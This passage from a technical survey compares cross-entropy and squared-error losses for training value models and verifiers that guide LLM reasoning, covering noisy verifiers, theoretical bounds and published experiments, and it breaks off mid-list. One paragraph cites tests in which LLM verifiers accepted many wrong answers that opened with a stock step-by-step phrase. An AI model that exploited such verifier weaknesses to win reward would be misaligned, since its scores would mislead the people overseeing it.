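The construction requires that no setting of the weights match every target exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that if some setting does, there are no local minima besides the global one. They leave open whether the number of local minima grows exponentially on natural data. Cross-entropy is convex only in the weights of the value head, when the hidden states stay fixed. Once training changes the rest of the network, neither loss is convex in the weights. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) reviews earlier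 theory that still found a higher density of local minima for squared error, and another study that trained with cross-entropy first and then switched to squared error to refine the solution.

Squared error performed poorly in a study of language modeling. In *On Sampling-Based Training Criteria for Neural Language Modeling*, Gao, Thulke and colleagues (2021) trained networks to give a separate probability to each word in vocabularies of about 30,000 and 200,000 words. Squared error has the same optimum as binary cross-entropy, but it gave much worse predictions, even after they changed optimizers, searched over learning rates and started from an already trained model. Adding a sigmoid helped only slightly.

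With 200,000 words, almost every correct probability is tiny, which is an extreme case for a value model. At a prediction of 1 in 200,000, the weight 2q(1 − q) is about 0.00001, but between 0.1 and 0.9 it varies by less than a factor of three. Squared error through a sigmoid should therefore be a serious handicap mainly on tasks where success is very rare or almost certain.

### One wrong verdict

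A verifier can mistakenly reject a correct answer. If the value model predicted 0.999 for that answer, the cross-entropy loss is about 6.9 and the squared error is about 1. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, which is the usual reason for considering it fragile.

However, the weight update depends on the error signal rather than the loss value. A lemma in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) implies that this signal is never larger than 1 with cross-entropy. In this example it is 0.999, about twice the signal from a failure when the model predicted 0.5. With squared error through a sigmoid it is only 0.002, so a single wrong verdict has almost no effect. But the model also learns just as little from a correct verdict that contradicts a confident prediction, because the error signal depends only on q and y, not on whether the verdict is right.

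Under both losses, it takes 999 correct labels at a prediction of 0.999 to balance the wrong one. With cross-entropy, each success gives a signal of −0.001 and the wrong label gives 0.999. Squared error multiplies both signals by the same weight, so the prediction settles at the same value under either loss but moves there at a different speed.

### A verifier that errs at a fixed rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by two error rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If the true value of a prefix is p, the verifier reports success with probability

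p̃ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p.

The training labels are then ordinary coin tosses with success probability p̃, so with enough data and a flexible network both losses lead to p̃. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive this relation for strictly proper losses in general. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the tree from the beginning changes as follows:

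| Prefix | True value | What both losses learn |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to fail | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Prompt | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Certain to succeed | 1 | 0.80 |

The distorted values keep the same order, so ranking still works, but every difference between them shrinks to 70% of its true size. A user who abandons prefixes valued below 0.2 would wrongly continue from any prefix with a true value between about 0.14 and 0.2. A user who wants a 99% chance of at least one success from B needs 44 continuations, but would run only 25 based on the distorted value, which gives a real chance of about 93%.

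An engineer who knows the error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ can recover the true value from either loss's prediction p̃ as (p̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). Menon and colleagues show how to estimate the rates from the predictions. If some prefixes are certain to fail and others are certain to succeed, the lowest prediction is ρ₀ and the highest is 1 − ρ₁. This estimate requires a flexible model. They suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extremes to limit the influence of outliers.

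The two losses do behave differently if the labels are corrected before training. Cai and colleagues apply the same formula to each verdict when training the policy. In this example, it turns a success into about 1.29 and a failure into about −0.14, and the average is still p. Squared error can use these labels directly. Cross-entropy with a label of 1.29 falls without limit as q approaches 1, so it has no minimum if the network can fit single outcomes. It is safer to put the distortion inside the loss by training 0.1 + 0.7q to match the raw verdicts. The cross-entropy for any one outcome then never exceeds about 2.3.

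Real error rates vary with an answer's wording and format. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as verifiers accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. They also cite an analysis of a rule-based checker in which more than 38% of the rejected answers were correct and had often been rejected for unusual formatting. Such errors can reverse the order of prefixes. Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of all correct answers, but accepts half of the wrong answers that contain the phrase and a tenth of the other wrong answers. A prefix that contains the phrase and has a true value of 0.2 then has a recorded success rate of 0.56, while a prefix that lacks the phrase and has a true value of 0.5 has a recorded rate of 0.45. Both losses would train the network to give the worse prefix the higher value.

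### Is cross-entropy less sensitive to noise?

With 0-or-1 verdicts, cross-entropy is no less sensitive to noise than squared error. If verdicts are wrong at fixed rates, both losses lead to the same distorted value, and a single wrong verdict moves a confident prediction more under cross-entropy than under squared error with the same sigmoid output. Besta and colleagues state that binary classification is less susceptible to reward noise and so gives more stable value estimates, but they offer no experiment to support this. They also compare 0-or-1 rewards with cross-entropy to a continuous range of rewards with squared error, so both the reward and the loss change.

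The claim may be true of a different kind of noise. If a reward that should be 1 arrives as 0.93 or 1.04, rounding it to 1 before training removes the noise, which helps either loss. *Stop Regressing* (2024) added random amounts to the rewards in a reinforcement learning dataset and found that performance dropped less with HL-Gauss than with squared error. But HL-Gauss is classification over many bins, and the noise changed the size of the rewards instead of turning successes into failures.

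There is some evidence for the opposite claim, that squared error is the more robust loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this to its being bounded. They randomly changed a share of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test data:

| Task | Labels changed | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
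| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 60% | 58.9% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 60% | 30.8% | 52.6% |
| News articles, 46 classes | 60% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 30% | 64.7% | 65.1% |

The film reviews are the closest to a value model's task because they have two possible labels, and the two losses performed almost equally well on them. The large gaps on images probably come from memorization. Deep networks can fit even random labels, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and cross-entropy pushes them strongly to fit a wrong label that the rest of the data contradicts. Training a value model for many passes over the same rollouts carries this risk, so stopping early is a natural precaution.

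The absolute error |q − y| did better than both on the film reviews, at 73.5%. For any prediction q, its losses for a success and a failure add up to 1, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that a loss with a constant sum keeps the same optimum when random errors affect all labels equally. But absolute error isn't proper, so minimizing it doesn't train a network to predict probabilities. No loss can be both strictly proper and robust to these errors, because a strictly proper loss has its minimum at the probability of success in the labels it receives, and random errors change that probability unless it is one half.

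### Starting and computing the output

A sigmoid head that starts with all weights and its constant b at zero predicts 0.5 for everything. If only 10% of the training rollouts succeed, the early updates mostly go into lowering that average. Engineers can avoid this by starting b at the log-odds of the base success rate r:

b = ln(r / (1 − r)).

If a fraction r of attempts succeed, setting the initial bias b of a sigmoid output to log(r/(1 − r)) makes predictions start near r. For r = 0.1, b is about −2.2, and the average cross-entropy at the start falls from 0.69 to 0.33. For a linear head, the equivalent is b = r. When successes are rare, starting a sigmoid output near r weakens the training signal from squared error. At r = 0.01, every prediction begins on the flat part of the sigmoid, and a prefix with a true value of 0.5 gets an average gradient of −0.01 at the logit, compared with −0.49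 under cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy also needs care with rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a prediction of 0.999 rounds to 1. If the answer then fails, the program takes the logarithm of zero and the loss is infinite. Limiting q to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 avoids the infinity, but it sets the error signal to zero outside that range, where the worst mistakes are. The better method never computes q and works from the logit:

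loss = max(z, 0) − yz + ln(1 + e^(−|z|)).

This formula equals the cross-entropy exactly, and its exponential can't overflow because the exponent is never positive. For a failure predicted at 0.999, z is about 6.907 and the formula gives a loss of 6.908.

Some value models have two outputs, z₀ for failure and z₁ for success, and convert them to probabilities with a softmax, which divides e^z for each output by the sum over both. The probability of success is

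e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀))),

a sigmoid of the difference z₁ − z₀. A two-class softmax with cross-entropy is therefore the same statistical model as a sigmoid with cross-entropy. Its training differs slightly, because each outcome moves z₁ and z₀ by equal amounts in opposite directions. Under plain gradient descent on the two outputs, their difference changes twice as fast as a single logit would at the same learning rate.

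## Which loss needs fewer outcomes to make good decisions?

Each outcome requires running a full rollout and judging whether it succeeded, so engineers want to make good decisions from as few outcomes as possible. Cross-entropy has a theoretical advantage over squared error when the best available choices almost always succeed or almost always fail. Otherwise, the two losses have about the same guarantees.

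In the simplest version of the problem, a learner makes a single decision. It sees a context, such as a prompt, and chooses one of A options, such as possible first steps. Failure is scored 1 and success 0, so lower is better. The training data are n independently drawn contexts, each with one outcome for every option. An engineer can collect such data by restarting a language model from the same prefix once per option.

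The learner fits a function that predicts each option's failure probability, then always chooses the option with the lowest prediction. Here, "policy" means this rule for choosing, not the language model that completes the answer. V is the policy's average failure probability, and V* is that of the best possible policy. V − V* is how much the learner's prediction errors raise the average failure probability. Predicting failures instead of successes makes no difference, because both losses treat the two outcomes symmetrically.

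### Two guarantees

Wang and colleagues bound the gap for each loss. They assume that the learner picks its function from a finite set of |F| candidates, that the set contains the true probabilities, and that the learner finds the candidate with the lowest loss on the data. With squared error, the gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√(D/n), where D = A ln(A|F|/δ).

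With cross-entropy, it is at most a constant times

√(V* × D/n) + D/n.

A guarantee that shrinks with the best policy's cost, as this one does, is called a first-order bound. Setting D and the constants to 1 gives a rough comparison for n = 10,000:

| Best policy's failure rate V* | Squared-error bound | Cross-entropy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0051 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

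Halving the squared-error bound always takes four times as many outcomes, but halving the cross-entropy bound takes only twice as many when V* is close to zero.

*Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proved the first result of this kind. Statisticians already had a first-order bound for learners that search directly for the policy with the fewest failures in the data, but that search is usually too slow to run. Fitting predictions first is much easier, but nobody had proved a first-order bound for it before this paper. The theorem's constants are large. With two options, two candidate functions, δ = 0.1 and V* = 0.0001, it guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.055 at n = 10,000. The bounds are more useful for predicting how the gap shrinks with more data than for predicting its size.

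### How small variance becomes small error

The proof starts by relating the learner's bad choices to its prediction errors. If the learner chooses an option that fails 10% of the time over one that fails 5% of the time, it must have ranked them in the wrong order, so its prediction errors for the two options add up to at least 0.05. The difference in failure rate between the chosen option and the best one is therefore never larger than the sum of the average errors for those two options.

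The next step measures those errors with the squared Hellinger distance between two biased coins:

h²(p, q) = ½(√p − √q)² + ½(√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

It is 0 when the coins are identical and 1 when one always fails and the other never does. Between 0.50 and 0.54 it is about 0.0008, but between 0.01 and 0.05 it is about 0.0078, nearly ten times as much for the same difference of 0.04. Wang and colleagues prove that

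|p − q| ≤ 8√p × h + 20h².

When failures are rare, p is small and so is the first term, so two coins at a given Hellinger distance must have closer probabilities. Averaging over contexts turns √p into √V*. If H is the average squared Hellinger distance between the predictions and the truth, summed over the options, the gap is at most a constant times √(V* × H) + H.

It remains to show that cross-entropy makes H small. Take one option and one wrong candidate. For each outcome, divide the probability that the wrong candidate assigns to it by the true probability, and take the square root. The average of this number over outcomes that follow the truth is

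√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − h².

The product of the numbers from n independent outcomes has an average of (1 − H)^n, which is at most e^(−nH). Training with cross-entropy can select the wrong candidate only if this product is at least 1. Since the product is never negative, the chance of that is no larger than its average, and so is at most e^(−nH). With |F| candidates, the chance of selecting any whose distance is H or more is at most |F|e^(−nH). This bound equals δ when H = ln(|F|/δ)/n, so H shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Having several options adds the factor A.

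With squared error, the average squared prediction error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but no faster when failures are rare. Taking the square root, the average size of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Foster and Krishnamurthy trace squared error's weakness to unequal noise. The variance in the noisiest context can degrade the results of ordinary squared error, even if that context is rare. The standard remedy is to divide each squared error by the variance of its outcome, which requires knowing the variances. Cross-entropy does roughly this automatically, since its excess loss for a small error is about the squared error divided by twice the outcome's variance.

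### A rare context can mislead squared error

Foster and Krishnamurthy also constructed a problem in which squared error misses the first-order bound. Their proof needed more than 100 million samples. Wang and colleagues simplified it so that it works for any n above 400. At n = 10,000, it has a common context, a rare one that appears once in 10,000 samples, and two candidate functions:

| Context | Option | True failure probability | Wrong function's prediction |
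|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 0.0000125 | 0.0025 |
| Common | 2 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Rare | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rare | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy chooses option 1 in the common context and fails about 0.006% of the time overall. A learner that selects the wrong function chooses option 2 in that context and fails about 0.13% of the time, 21 times as often.

Suppose that the rare context appears once in the data, that option 1 happens to succeed there, and that option 1 never fails in the common context. The total losses for option 1 are then:

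| | True function | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, common context | 0.000002 | 0.062 |
| Squared error, rare context | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, common context | 0.12 | 25 |
| Cross-entropy, rare context | 0.69 | 0 |

A success is coded as 0, so predicting 0.0025 for one gives a squared error of 0.00000625. Even 9,999 such errors add up to less than the loss from one coin toss in the rare context, so the learner selects the wrong function. Under cross-entropy, the same prediction gives a loss of about 0.0025 each time, so the common context easily outweighs the rare one.

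In the general theorem, V* is at most 1/n and, with probability at least 0.1, the gap is at least 1/(32√n). For n = 10,000, these limits are 0.0001 and about 0.0003. Squared error does worse than this in the actual problem, with a gap of about 0.0012 in about 24% of datasets. For cross-entropy, H is about 0.0011 in this problem, so by the Hellinger argument the chance of selecting the wrong function is at most about 0.000015.

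The counterexample also applies to a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, even though option 2 has a fixed cost of 0.00125 or 0.5 in the published construction. If option 2 instead fails with probability 0.00125 or 0.5, both policies keep the same average costs. The learner also selects the same function, because both candidates make the same predictions for option 2 and its outcomes therefore add the same amount to their losses.

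This result depends on having few candidates. When the model can set every prediction independently, both losses achieve first-order bounds, because both then predict the observed averages (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*). In this example, option 2 would fail about 12 times in the common context and option 1 usually not at all, so a table of failure rates would nearly always lead to the right choice.

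The theorem also uses a different problem for each n. If the engineer collected 100,000 samples for the problem above, squared error would lead to the wrong function in only about 2.5% of datasets.

### Mean absolute error and mean squared error

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub and colleagues, attributes the difference to the kind of prediction error that matters for decisions. The first step of the proof bounds the gap by the mean absolute errors at two options, which are the average sizes of the errors there. The root mean squared error is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so a bound based on it is looser, sometimes much looser. Suppose a value model is right everywhere except in a context that occurs 1 time in 10,000, where it predicts 0 instead of 0.5. Its mean absolute error is 0.00005, but its root mean squared error is 0.005, a hundred times as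 large.

The researchers use such a case to prove that cross-entropy can leave a root mean squared error of 1/(2√n) while the mean absolute error is of order 1/n. In a similar problem, they show that squared error has at least an 18% chance of leaving a mean absolute error of at least 1/(3√n), even though the average outcome is almost perfect. For n = 10,000, that bound is about 0.0033.

Training directly on the absolute error wouldn't help, because that loss isn't proper. Cross-entropy is proper, and it still gives a small mean absolute error when outcomes are nearly certain. This helps when choosing between options, but the mean squared error of a critic's advantages can still be large because of a few rare prefixes.

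### When success is rare

Wang and colleagues note that a refined version of their argument replaces V*, the best policy's failure rate, with V*(1 − V*). This is also small when V* is close to 1, so the bound shrinks on hard tasks where even the best policy nearly always fails.

If the best policy succeeds 1% of the time, no policy's success rate can be more than 0.01 lower. In the rough comparison at n = 10,000, the squared-error bound is also 0.01, which every policy already meets, while the cross-entropy bound is 0.0011.

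The counterexample also works for rare successes if its probabilities are treated as chances of success and the learner chooses the option with the highest prediction. The best policy then takes option 2 in the common context and succeeds about 0.13% of the time. The wrong function leads the learner to choose option 1 instead, which lowers the success rate to about 0.006%. Squared error still selects the wrong function in about 24% of datasets, and the resulting policy loses about 95% of the successes.

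A further refinement covers a mixture of easy and hard contexts. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, prove that the mean absolute error under cross-entropy is at most a constant times

√(average of p(1 − p) × ln(|F|/δ) / n) + ln(|F|/δ) / n.

The average is taken over contexts. Suppose half of them have a success probability of 0.01 and half have 0.99. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0099 in every context, even though the overall success rate is 0.5, the value at which p(1 − p) is largest. The first term is about seven times smaller than it would be in a bound based on the overall rate, and reaching the same level takes about 50 times fewer outcomes. Values near the end of an answer may often follow this pattern, because by then the answer is usually either nearly right or too flawed to fix.

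### Costs between 0 and 1

Cross-entropy can fail to exploit low variance when costs can take values between 0 and 1. For example, an option that always costs exactly 0.5 has no variance, so a learner could in principle take advantage of its predictability. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can do this by using maximum likelihood to fit the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. The main term of the learner's bound then depends on the variance of the costs, which makes it a second-order bound.

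They also prove that cross-entropy can't achieve this in general. In their counterexample, option 1 fails with probability 0.5 + 1/(8√n), and option 2 always costs 0.5. The best policy takes option 2, so its cost has zero variance. The learner chooses between the true function and one that predicts 0.5 for both options. With probability at least one quarter, option 1 fails in fewer than half of the n samples. Cross-entropy and squared error then both favor the wrong function, and the proof breaks the tie between the options in favor of option 1. The resulting policy's expected cost exceeds the best policy's by 1/(8√n), or about 0.00125 for n near 10,000.

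The fixed cost of 0.5 is essential because replacing it with a fair coin, whose variance is 0.25, would remove the low variance that the learner was supposed to exploit. Li and Jun rely on the rule that a cost between 0 and 1 with average p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), and reaches this limit only if every cost is 0 or 1.

For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, a variance-based bound on the predictions therefore offers no improvement over the p(1 − p) bound that cross-entropy already has. The distinction could matter for graded rewards or bootstrapped targets, which can take values between 0 and 1.

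### Experiments outside language models

Foster and Krishnamurthy tested the idea on more than 500 classification datasets. The learner chose a label for each example and found out only whether that label was right, so it also had to explore. Switching from squared error to cross-entropy, with the same exploration rule, produced 55 more significant wins than losses. A new exploration rule designed for low error rates added another 11 net wins. The switch to cross-entropy also replaced a linear output with a sigmoid, so the change in loss may not explain all of the improvement.

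The 2024 study by Ayoub and colleagues better isolates the effect of the loss. It uses fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a value function to bootstrapped targets, and gives both losses the same sigmoid output and the same data. In one task, an underpowered car has 800 steps to reach a hilltop, and the penalty for failing is 1. The data came from up to 30,000 random attempts. Training with cross-entropy produced a nearly optimal policy from datasets with a single successful attempt, and it needed fewer attempts than squared error whether the data held 1, 5 or 30 successes. It also needed less data to balance a pendulum. Optimization may explain part of the gap, because squared error through a sigmoid isn't convex and the optimizer wasn't guaranteed to find its minimum.

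With deep networks, cross-entropy beat squared error on the Atari game Seaquest but performed about the same on Asterix. The researchers called the comparison with a more complex many-bin method inconclusive.

In *Rectifying Regression*, Ayoub and colleagues return to the pendulum. They collected 45 datasets by pushing it at random until it fell, usually after about six steps, and tested whether the learned policies could keep it up for 3,000 steps. With a small set of fixed input features, cross-entropy and a many-bin loss both led to fewer falls than squared error. With a richer set, all three performed similarly, although cross-entropy learned fastest. This fits the theory, in which the losses differ less as the model becomes more flexible. But this is a single task, and the output function probably changed along with the loss, because the squared-error fit used a closed-form solution,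 which implies a linear output.

### What the guarantees assume

The bounds require the true probabilities to be among the candidates. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that when they aren't, either loss can select a candidate with a mean absolute error of 0.05 even if the best candidate's error is 0.01 and data is unlimited. In general, the selected candidate's error can be half the square root of the best candidate's error.

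Cross-entropy can do much worse than squared error when predictions come close to 0 or 1. Suppose every prefix is certain to fail. One candidate predicts 0 for 99% of prefixes and 1 for the other 1%, and a second candidate predicts 0.3 for all prefixes. Their mean absolute errors are 0.01 and 0.3. Squared error selects the first candidate, but cross-entropy selects the second, because predicting 1 for a prefix that fails gives an infinite loss. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, but cross-entropy would still select the second candidate if the first gave that 1% of prefixes a logit above about 36. Keeping all predictions at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 restores a guarantee similar to that for squared error.

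The 2024 theorem extends the first-order bound to sequential decisions made with fitted Q-iteration, but it needs further assumptions. It assumes that the data cover every situation a policy might reach, that the candidate functions can represent each new round of targets exactly, that the samples are independent, and that the set of candidates is finite.

If F contains every possible setting of a network's billion 16-bit weights, ln|F| is about 11 billion, so the bounds are uninformative until there are more outcomes than that. They are more useful for a small head on a frozen language model. When the head is a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of fixed features, Foster and Krishnamurthy replace ln|F| with roughly the number of features times a logarithm. The bounds also do not account for pretraining, and they assume that the learner finds the lowest loss, whereas gradient descent may stop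 early or settle at a higher loss.

In the formulas, n is the number of independent samples. All prefixes of a rollout share one outcome, so setting n to the number of labeled prefixes would make either loss look far more reliable than it is.

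## Which loss works better for verifiers and guided decoding?

Published experiments don't show a clear winner. In the most direct comparison, models trained with cross-entropy and squared error choose correct answers about equally often with one base model, and cross-entropy does about a point better with another. Most other studies of verifiers and guided decoding change the labels, the output layer or the amount of training along with the loss.

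These models score attempts at new problems, where nobody knows the right answer and the automatic check that labeled the training data isn't available. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of N complete answers, while guided decoding uses the model's scores for unfinished answers.

### Earlier systems

OpenAI's 2021 verifier (Cobbe and colleagues) learned to predict the final outcome at every token of a solution. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* that this worked better than predicting it only at the last token. They describe squared error as the typical loss for verifiers that learn from final outcomes, and binary cross-entropy as the loss for verifiers that learn from a label on each step. Verifiers of these two kinds can therefore differ in loss as well as labels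 when they are compared.

Other researchers used similar predictions to steer text as the model writes it. FUDGE (2021) predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have a desired attribute, and uses that prediction to adjust the next-token probabilities. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) can also generate several blocks of text and keep the one with the highest value. Choosing between blocks made better use of extra computation than adjusting every token. This finding is about how to use a value model, not how to train one.

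The outcome-supervised value model (OVM) of Yu and colleagues has a linear head and is trained with squared error. The label for every token is the final outcome. Their main experiments vary the labels and the search method but keep the loss the same. In the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24, their language model solved 11% of puzzles in one attempt. Picking the best of 20 finished answers raised this to 65.3%, and using the value model to guide 20 unfinished answers raised it to 78.7%.

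How well a model guided the search also depended on its training labels. When Yu and colleagues trained a model to judge whether each step was logically correct, it failed to guide the search in the Game of 24, where a valid calculation often doesn't lead to a solution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same kind of model guided the search as well as the OVM did.

Lee and colleagues kept squared error but replaced the copied outcomes with success rates. They sampled several solutions to each problem and labeled each token with the fraction of correct solutions among those identical up to and including that token. Suppose three solutions share an opening and only one is correct. Every token in the opening gets the label 1/3. One incorrect solution then branches off, and the rest of its tokens get 0. The tokens that the other two still share get 1/2. After those two separate,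 the remaining tokens get 0 in the incorrect solution and 1 in the correct one.

These labels look more informative than copied outcomes, but over a whole dataset they define the same training problem. Let m solutions share an opening, with outcomes y₁ to yₘ and average outcome ȳ. For any prediction v,

Σ(v − yᵢ)² = m(v − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The left side is the loss with copied outcomes. The first term on the right is the loss with the averaged label, counted once for each solution. The last term doesn't depend on v, so both kinds of label give the same total gradient. The same is true of cross-entropy, because it is linear in the label. Averaging can still make individual batches less noisy, since a batch rarely contains all the solutions that share an opening.

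Lee and colleagues found that predictions were somewhat more accurate with the averaged labels. The root mean squared error fell from 0.281 to 0.258 with one language model and from 0.247 to 0.241 with another. If both verifiers trained on the same solutions, the gain must come from less noisy batches or other differences in training. The remaining error looks large partly because they estimated the true values from 256 solutions per problem. Late in a solution, often none of the others has exactly the same prefix, so the estimate is a single 0 or 1.

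### Value-Guided Search

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model with cross-entropy on 2.5 million rollouts from about 45,000 maths problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled 14 solutions from DeepSeek models of four sizes, to get a wide variety of partial solutions, and cut each solution at four random points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then finished the answer from every cut, so all the labels came from the same model's completions.

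The researchers removed the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 rollouts failed. Some of these were probably ambiguous or unanswerable, but the filter also makes hard problems look easier. If the model has a 1% chance of success from every prefix of a problem, the chance of at least one success in 56 rollouts is about 43%, so the filter removes about 57% of such problems. The rest have an average observed success rate of 0.01 / 0.43, or about 2.3%. A value model trained with either loss would learn this inflated rate.

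The value model has three output classes: correct, incorrect and unfinished. An answer is unfinished if it reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens, which happened to as many as half of the smallest model's answers. A softmax turns the three outputs into probabilities, and the probability of "correct" is the value. This differs from classification over many bins, because the classes are kinds of outcome rather than ranges of value. If q is the predicted probability of success and r is the predicted probability of the failure type that occurred, the loss is

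−ln q for a success, and −ln r = −ln(1 − q) − ln(r / (1 − q)) for a failure.

The terms in q are ordinary binary cross-entropy. The extra term for a failure trains the model to distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones. With predictions of 0.7 for correct, 0.2 for incorrect and 0.1 for unfinished, an unfinished answer has a loss of 2.30, of which 1.20 comes from the binary part and 1.10 from predicting the type of failure. Training on the type of failure might help the network learn useful features, so even replacing this loss with binary cross-entropy could change the results.

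Wang and colleagues applied the loss at every token that the finishing model wrote and averaged it within each rollout, so long and short rollouts counted equally. They found this token-by-token training important for performance. The value model started as a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with a small two-layer network in place of its output layer, and they trained it for five passes over the data.

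The search builds each solution in blocks of 4,096 tokens, up to a maximum of four blocks. At each stage, the language model writes two alternative next blocks for every unfinished solution that the search has kept. The value model scores the results, and the search keeps half of them. With larger budgets, several searches run separately to preserve variety. At the end, a weighted majority vote sums the predicted values of the solutions that share each final answer and selects the answer with the largest total.

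Wang and colleagues tested the search on 120 problems from four high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. With a budget of 256 generations, the average accuracies were:

| Scoring model | Search, then weighted vote | Weighted vote only |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| Bradley–Terry model, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.3% | 40.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 41.6% | 41.2% |
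| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7 billion parameters | 40.2% | 39.8% |

A plain majority vote, which needs no scoring model, reached 39.7%. Across three runs of the search, the standard deviation was 1.0 point for the value model and 0.5 for the Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers chose the blocks at random but kept the weighted vote, accuracy fell, so the value model helps during the search as well as in the final vote.

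The Bradley–Terry model comes closest to a comparison of losses, because it has nearly the same network. It learns from pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem. If f is the score, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(f(correct) − f(incorrect)),

where σ is the sigmoid. Adding the same number to every score for a problem leaves this loss unchanged. The model can therefore learn which answer is better without learning how likely either is to succeed.

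The value model led the Bradley–Terry model by 3.4 points on average, but it had far more training. The Bradley–Terry model made one pass over about 122,000 pairs of complete answers, while the value model made five passes over 2.5 million rollouts and learned at every token. The value model was 3.3 to 6.1 points ahead on three of the four competitions and 1.1 points behind on the fourth, AIME 2024, which the researchers had used to choose the final version of both models.

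Neither the paper nor its appendices include a run with squared error. Wang and colleagues justify cross-entropy by citing earlier theory and experiments, including *Stop Regressing*. Their system shows that cross-entropy works at this scale, but squared error might have done just as well with the same data and network.

### Several rollouts from one prefix

A soft target is a success rate, and it may seem natural to fit a rate with squared error. But cross-entropy still follows directly from the probability of the data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, point out that the number of successes from a prefix has a binomial distribution. If the model predicts q, the probability of K successes in k rollouts is

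P(K | q) = C(k, K) × q^K × (1 − q)^(k−K),

where C(k, K) is the number of orders in which the K successes could occur. That number doesn't depend on q, so it has no effect on training. The negative logarithm of the rest is k times the cross-entropy on the success rate ȳ = K/k. If every prefix has the same number of rollouts, the factor k only rescales the loss. If the numbers differ, each prefix should count in proportion to its k.

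Suppose one prefix has a single rollout, which succeeds, and another has nine, of which three succeed. If the network can't distinguish the prefixes and the two soft targets count equally, it learns their average, (1 + 1/3) / 2, or about 0.67. Weighting the targets by their rollout counts, 1 and 9, gives 0.4, the success rate over all ten rollouts. Squared error needs the same weights, because the variance of a success rate over k rollouts is p(1 − p)/k. The averaged labels of Lee and colleagues are weighted this way automatically, since a shared opening appears in the loss once for every solution that contains it.

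Weighting by k can give too much influence to heavily sampled prefixes if the network has to make one prediction for prefixes with different true values. Suppose those values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of a label around 0.5 is then 0.25 with one rollout and about 0.066 with eight, so the label from eight rollouts should get about four times the weight of a single outcome, rather than the eight times that weighting by k would give it. Extra rollouts reduce the uncertainty about one prefix's value, but not the variation between prefixes. With a fixed budget, sampling more prefixes can therefore be better than sampling more rollouts from each.

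Labels estimated from eight rollouts, a common choice, are noisy. If the true value is 0.5, the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.18. If the true value is 0.02, all eight rollouts fail 85% of the time, giving a label of 0. With either loss, the network can't learn the difference between 0.02 and 0 from one such label and has to learn it from many similar prefixes.

Sun and colleagues' method, ComMCS, reduces the noise without generating more rollouts. The value of a prefix is the average value after its next step, so the success rate measured after a randomly chosen next step also estimates the prefix's value. ComMCS takes a weighted average of this estimate and the success rate measured from the prefix itself. In the tree with branches worth 0.7 and 0.1, eight rollouts from the prompt estimate its value of 0.4 with a variance of 0.030. Eight rollouts after a random first step estimate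 the same value with a variance of about 0.109, because the choice of branch is also random. Weighting the two estimates by 0.78 and 0.22 gives a variance of about 0.0235, about the same as ten rollouts from the prompt.

With fixed weights, the mixture is correct on average, but ComMCS sets the weights using the same noisy success rates, which can introduce bias. For example, if all eight rollouts fail, the estimated variance is already zero, so ComMCS leaves the label at 0.

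### Direct comparisons

Sun and colleagues also compared the losses directly. A seven-billion-parameter language model wrote 15 solutions to each training problem from the MATH dataset. The researchers split the solutions into steps and estimated the value of each prefix with eight rollouts, which gave 180,000 training examples. They then trained verifiers from two base models, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath, with each of three losses:

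- squared error on the success rate, with a sigmoid output;
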